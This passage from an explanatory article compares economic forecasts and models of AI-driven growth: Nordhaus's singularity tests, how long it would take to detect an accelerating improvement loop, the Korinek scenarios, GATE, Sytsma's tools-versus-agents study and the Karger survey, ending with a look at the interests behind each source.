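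William Nordhaus's 2021 paper *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* proposed tests for whether a singularity is approaching. The tests depend mainly on how well computing can replace other inputs and products. Suppose computing receives 10 percent of all spending and its price falls by 90 percent. If the elasticity of substitution is 1.5, computing's share of spending rises to 26 percent, and it can take over more and more of the economy. If the elasticity is 0.5, its share falls to 3 percent, and growth depends on everything else, as in Baumol's account. An approaching singularity should also bring faster productivity growth and a rising share of income for the owners of capital. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

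The newer evidence on these tests is mixed. AI companies' revenue is growing much faster than the economy, so AI's share of spending is rising. This would happen before a singularity, but it also happens at first with any successful new product, including products that never replace much else. The elasticity of 0.25 in software development and the executives' answers about productivity are evidence against a singularity.

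GDP growth could also be misleading, because a boom in building data centres could raise it for several years even if the AI agents running in them did little useful work.

### How late could the warning come?

If a loop did become strong enough, observers might not recognise it for some time. Li and colleagues calculate how long recognition would take in a model where AI software improves through ideas that arrive at random times. Their observer has the unrealistic advantage of seeing every idea as it arrives and knowing both the starting pace of progress and how much each idea would speed up the next. She only has to decide, with a 5 percent chance of error either way, whether progress is steady or accelerating towards a singularity.

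The number of ideas she needs to see is roughly

n = 3.2 / ℓ^(2/3)

where ℓ is the proportional increase in the pace of discovery that each idea brings. If ideas are an eighth as powerful, she needs four times as many, but together they amount to only half as much acceleration. She can therefore decide earlier when progress consists of many small steps. The table assumes that AI software initially doubles in capability about every 4.5 months and that returns to research are about 1.4.

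| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Average time until she can decide | Average time left before the singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | about 8 days |

Li and colleagues present these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. A real observer would do worse. If she didn't know the starting pace, she would probably need about 1.6 times as many ideas. If she didn't know how strong the acceleration was, no fixed number of ideas would be enough, because a sufficiently weak acceleration looks like steady growth.

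Acceleration would take longer to detect in GDP than in a record of ideas. Suppose that world growth starts at 3 percent a year and normally varies by about 1.5 percentage points around its trend. If the trend rose by a tenth of a point every year, detecting the rise with the same 5 percent chance of error would take about 31 years of data, and growth would by then have reached 6 percent. If the trend rose by a full point every year, detection would take about seven years, and growth would by then be close to 10 percent.

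## What growth do forecasters and economic models expect, and why do they differ?

Published expectations run from a fraction of a percentage point of extra growth to 30 percent a year or more. Some of that gap comes from comparing forecasts with conditional scenarios, rather than from disagreement. A forecast is a judgement about what will happen, while a conditional scenario is an estimate of what would happen if, say, AI did half of all office work by 2030. Someone who thinks that condition is unlikely can accept the estimate without expecting the growth.

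The economist Daron Acemoglu has one of the lowest forecasts. He expects AI to add less than 2 percent to US GDP over ten years. He multiplies the share of work that AI will do by labour's share of costs and by the saving on each task. He thinks most tasks that AI can help with are either low in value or hard to automate reliably. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) uses a similar calculation and gets 20 percent over ten years. It starts from a finding that AI makes workers 81 percent more productive, and it assumes that each year's better models cut the time per task by a further 8 percent.

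At the high end, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has spoken of growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, and Davidson takes 30 percent seriously. No country has sustained 20 percent, not even Japan in the 1960s or China more recently, according to Vox's *How AI could explode the economy*.

Most of the other figures come from a survey and three models. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveys economists and others for their forecasts and cites projections from the Penn Wharton Budget Model and the OECD. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates how three paths for AI would affect the US economy by 2030. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports results from GATE, Epoch AI's model of automation. *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025) compares an economy of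 AI agents with one that uses AI only as a tool.

In the table, a plus sign means percentage points on top of the growth that would happen anyway. Forecasts come first, then conditional scenarios.

| Whose figure | Date | Period | Condition | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 2025 | to 2035 | none | + about 0.15 points |
| Acemoglu | 2024 | ten years | none | + under 0.2 points |
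| OECD | 2025 | ten years | none | + 0.4 to 1.3 points (labour productivity) |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 2025 | ten years | none | + 1.8 points (productivity) |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | 2026 | 2045–2049 | none | 2.5% |
| Moll and Imas | 2026 | next 10 to 15 years | none | 4 to 5% |
| Davidson | 2021 | this century | none | more than a 10% chance of 30% or more |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | 2026 | 2045–2049 | AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030 | 3.5% |
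| Sytsma | 2025 | 2025–2045 | agents instead of tools | + 3.8 points |
| Korinek and colleagues | 2026 | year to January 2030 | modest, substantial or extreme change | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% |
| Amodei | | | powerful AI | 10 to 15% |
| Potlogea and Ho | 2025 | no fixed date | AI can do 30% of tasks | over 20% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2023 | this century | AI can replace people in most or all work | about an even chance of 30% or more |

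### What separates 2 percent growth from 15

In Korinek and colleagues' model, the effect of AI depends mainly on the share of all work that it can do or help with, the share of that work for which people use it, and how much each use raises their productivity. The scenarios also differ in how often AI replaces workers instead of helping them, and in how many new tasks appear for people to do. Without AI, the model's economy would grow by 2 percent a year.

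| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that AI can do or help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which people use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work actually done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain from each use | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Uses in which AI replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
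| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The first two shares and the productivity gain (on the model's logarithmic scale) are each only 2.5 to 3 times as high in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. But the model multiplies the three together, so their combined effect is 20 times as large.

Korinek and colleagues change all their assumptions at once, which hides how much each one matters. The next table roughly separates the effects by solving their equations again, starting with the substantial scenario and swapping in the extreme scenario's assumptions one at a time. The calculations assume that people who lose their jobs find new ones immediately, and they leave out the small contribution from research, so the first and last rows differ from the published 5.4 and 15.4 percent.

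| What changes | GDP growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.6% |
| Each use brings the larger productivity gain | 6.7% |
| AI replaces more workers and creates no new tasks | 6.9% |
| People use AI for 60% of the work it can do, up from 40% | 7.8% |
| AI can do or help with 50% of all work, up from 30% | 8.3% |
| Both of the last two, so that AI does 30% of all work, up from 12% | 12.2% |
| Everything | 19.3% |

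No single input is enough to bring this model's result to 15 percent. The amount of work done with AI comes closest, and that amount depends about equally on what developers can build and how quickly firms adopt it. Unemployment accounts for most of the difference between 19.3 percent and the published figure.

In the simpler task model of Aghion and colleagues, changing the assumed pace of automation is enough to change the growth forecast. With an elasticity of 0.5, the limit on growth is 4 percent a year if agents take over 1.75 percent of people's remaining tasks each year, and 15 percent if they take over 7.25 percent. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have taken over tasks at about the slower pace since 1950.

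Even the extreme scenario doesn't produce runaway growth. In this model, AI helps research only by enlarging the economy and therefore the research budget. By 2030 the stock of ideas is just 0.6 percent larger than it would be without AI, and better ideas don't improve AI. Korinek and colleagues include any gains from AI improving itself in the productivity figures they assume. They say that the model therefore can't produce a singularity, and that it probably understates AI's effect on innovation.

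They also leave out robots and stop at 2030. If the same equations were run beyond that, AI would eventually do all cognitive work, and growth would fall back towards its old rate. The 15 percent reflects a very large one-time rise in the level of output that happens quickly.

The scenarios are also too similar to distinguish using current data. They differ by no more than a few tenths of a percent of GDP up to mid-2026, and almost all the divergence comes after 2027.

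### GATE and the missing $25 trillion

GATE projects faster growth. In the model, investment pays for chips, better chip designs and better software, which expand the AI workforce and the range of tasks it can do. Growth passes 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks, and 30 percent a year when it has automated 50 to 70 percent.

Tasks in GATE are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of about 0.6, so this result surprised even Potlogea and Ho. It is less strange given the limits on output. In the simple task model, making 30 percent of work instantaneous at that elasticity raises output by at most about 2.5 times, even if every displaced worker moves to a slow task. Growth of 20 percent a year would reach that limit in five years. GATE's growth rates therefore depend on automation continuing to spread very quickly.

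Potlogea and Ho tried to slow growth in the model by adding three assumptions: AI developers capture only part of the value they create, so they invest less; investors don't know whether AI will ever automate more than 30 percent of tasks; and workers never move to new tasks, which makes the bottlenecks worse. With all three, growth is still 12 percent a year when AI has automated 40 percent of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation.

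GATE's weak point is investment. The model implies that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of GWP and fifty times the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had promised for their Stargate data centres. The figure is so high because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so reaching full automation even slightly sooner would be worth an enormous amount. Two of the three changes, those to developers' rewards and investors' confidence, lower the figure only to about 15 percent of GWP.

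Potlogea and Ho say they can't fully explain the gap. They take it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but also say that investors may see something the model leaves out. The second explanation seems at least as likely. Less investment also means slower automation, and so less growth at any given stage. The default version of the model predicted 23 percent growth for 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely.

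Sceptics object that GATE has no explicit delay while firms adopt AI, no separate treatment of robots and no companies with the market power to restrict output. Some AI researchers think it is too cautious, because the model doesn't let software advance rapidly while the rest of the economy grows normally, and because technology outside AI never improves in it. Potlogea and Ho find it reassuring that the criticism comes from both sides, though errors in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel out. They conclude only that nobody should be 99 percent sure whether explosive growth will happen this century.

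### Tools or agents?

In a study for RAND, a research organisation, Sytsma compared growth with and without AI agents. In "Tool World", AI only helps people work. In "Agent World", AI systems do tasks at least as well as people and can copy themselves. He ran a growth model for 2025 to 2045 many times, using different plausible values. Annual growth was on average 3.8 percentage points higher in Agent World than in Tool World, and the median difference was 2.6 points.

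The average overstates the difference between the two worlds in a typical run. A steady gap of 3.8 points would make Agent World 2.1 times as large as Tool World after twenty years, but the reported figure is about 3.6 times. A minority of runs with explosive growth raise that figure, including some in which Agent World ends up several orders of magnitude larger. The median gap would make Agent World only 1.7 times as large.

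The gap depends most on assumptions about how many agents a given amount of computing power can run and how much of the economy's investment goes into computing. It also depends heavily on how much of the research agents do. Where they make up at least 90 percent of the research workforce, Agent World is growing at least 25 percentage points faster by 2045. Partial automation of research brings much smaller gains, as the models with bottlenecks imply.

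Sytsma doesn't predict either world. He assumes that developers have solved the safety problems of autonomous agents and that the transition costs little. He calculates that doing without agents would be justified only if the benefits his model leaves out, such as safety and stability, were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times a year's GDP.

### What do economists expect if AI advances rapidly?

Karger and colleagues ran their survey from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with an unusually accurate forecasting record) and 401 members of the public. Participants spent about eight hours on it. They first forecast the US growth they actually expected, then the growth they would expect if AI progress were slow, moderate or rapid.

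In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 while matching their current cost and reliability, and automated researchers finish years of work in months or days. Economists gave this scenario a 14 percent chance on average, superforecasters 13 percent and the public 18 percent. The table shows each group's median forecast of average yearly growth.

| Group | 2025–2029, expected | 2025–2029, if rapid | 2045–2049, expected | 2045–2049, if rapid |
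|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists' growth forecast of 2.5 percent is a little above the 1.9 to 2.1 percent in most official and private forecasts for the next few years. Even if AI progresses rapidly, they expect it to have raised growth by only one percentage point fifteen years or more after it overtakes people at most tasks. They also expect 55 percent of adults still to be working or looking for work in 2050, compared with 62 percent now.

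Their most common explanation is that firms will take a long time to adopt the technology, as they did with electricity, cars and personal computers. They also mention an ageing population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips. In the task model with an elasticity of 0.5, growth would be 3.5 percent if machines took over people's remaining work at 1.5 percent a year, slightly slower than they have since 1950. Something would have to keep automation that slow for decades, even though AI could do most jobs as cheaply as people. Regulation or a strong preference for human workers might do that, but it is a big assumption about technology this capable.

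The medians also don't show how uncertain forecasters were. Assuming rapid progress, the typical economist gave a range of 1 to 7 percent growth for 2045 to 2049, and a few AI experts expected well over 10 percent. No group's median came close to 30 percent.

It is hard to know how much weight to give these answers. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions, which is weak evidence that they can forecast the economy of 2050. The economists know the subject, but only about 3 percent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues reweighted their answers, but this changed the growth forecasts little.

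### Is the disagreement about AI or about economics?

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the wide range of forecasts largely to disagreement about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost anything a person can. AI researchers expect AGI, but most economists don't. Cunningham similarly argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree about AI, not about economics.

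In the survey, however, economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61 percent chance and still forecast ordinary growth. Karger and colleagues found that economists disagreed mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it would arrive.

Part of this dispute comes from how each side treats adoption. Karger and colleagues' scenarios describe what AI can do, so any view about how slowly firms will use it counts as a view about economics. In the models, growth depends on how much work AI actually does, and for a given share of work their growth figures are fairly close. With AI doing 30 percent of work, growth is 15 percent in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario and over 20 percent in GATE's default version. The models differ much more on when, if ever, AI will do that much work.

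Substitutability affects growth more when automation is fast. If agents take over 7.25 percent of people's remaining tasks each year, the limit on growth is 11 percent with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3, 15 percent with 0.5 and 30 percent with 0.75. At 1.75 percent of tasks a year, the same elasticities give limits of 3, 4 and 7.5 percent. Economists who strongly disagree about bottlenecks could therefore make similar forecasts if they all expect slow adoption.

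Whether AI automates research matters more over longer periods. In Korinek and colleagues' model, automating research adds almost nothing by 2030, because extra research takes decades to have its full effect and the model doesn't let new ideas improve AI. In Sytsma's model, it can add 25 points or more by 2045. Forecasts for the next few years can therefore leave out research automation and lose little accuracy, unless AI research itself speeds up a great deal, but forecasts for 2050 need to include it.

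Beliefs about normal growth also pull forecasts towards recent growth rates. Economists in the survey often cited historical growth rates, but a forecaster who starts from Roodman's twelve thousand years of data will reach a very different forecast.

The public's answers suggest how strong this pull might be. In August 2026, Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults, asking when AI would be able to do various tasks, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. Using the median answers, the model projects that GDP will be about 8 percent higher by 2030 than it would be without AI, which means average growth of about 3.5 percent a year from 2025 to 2029. When Karger and colleagues asked the public for the growth rate directly, the median answer for the same years was 2.4 percent. The surveys were months apart and used different samples, and the model might overstate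 AI's effect on growth. But people may also start from the usual growth rate and adjust it too little for the changes in AI that they themselves expect.

### Who has a stake in the answer?

Korinek heads Anthropic's work on the economics of transformative AI, according to NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026). The Anthropic Institute published the scenarios. Anthropic benefits if investors and governments believe AI will transform the economy. The paper gives no probabilities and says it doesn't necessarily represent the company's views.

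Its most dramatic number has been repeated without those cautions. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told the IMF and World Bank meetings in October 2026 that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030, Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reports. That figure comes from the extreme scenario, which requires very fast adoption. A month earlier, Clark had told NPR that AI would probably spread through the economy more slowly than people think.

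There are also reasons to think the model isn't simply advertising. Korinek and colleagues published their equations, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets anyone try other assumptions. They assume productivity gains for 2026 that are about a quarter as large, on a logarithmic scale, as an estimate from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI. Few companies would advertise a future in which their product leaves 18 percent of office and professional workers unemployed. Still, the assumptions for 2030 are guesses, and an outside economist might have made the middle scenario less ambitious.

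Other sources have interests too. About half of the AI experts in Karger and colleagues' survey worked for AI companies, and the group was more optimistic about growth than the economists were. Open Philanthropy funded both the survey and Davidson's 2021 report, which reached very different conclusions. On the other side, Moll and Imas stand to win a bet if growth stays below 15 percent.
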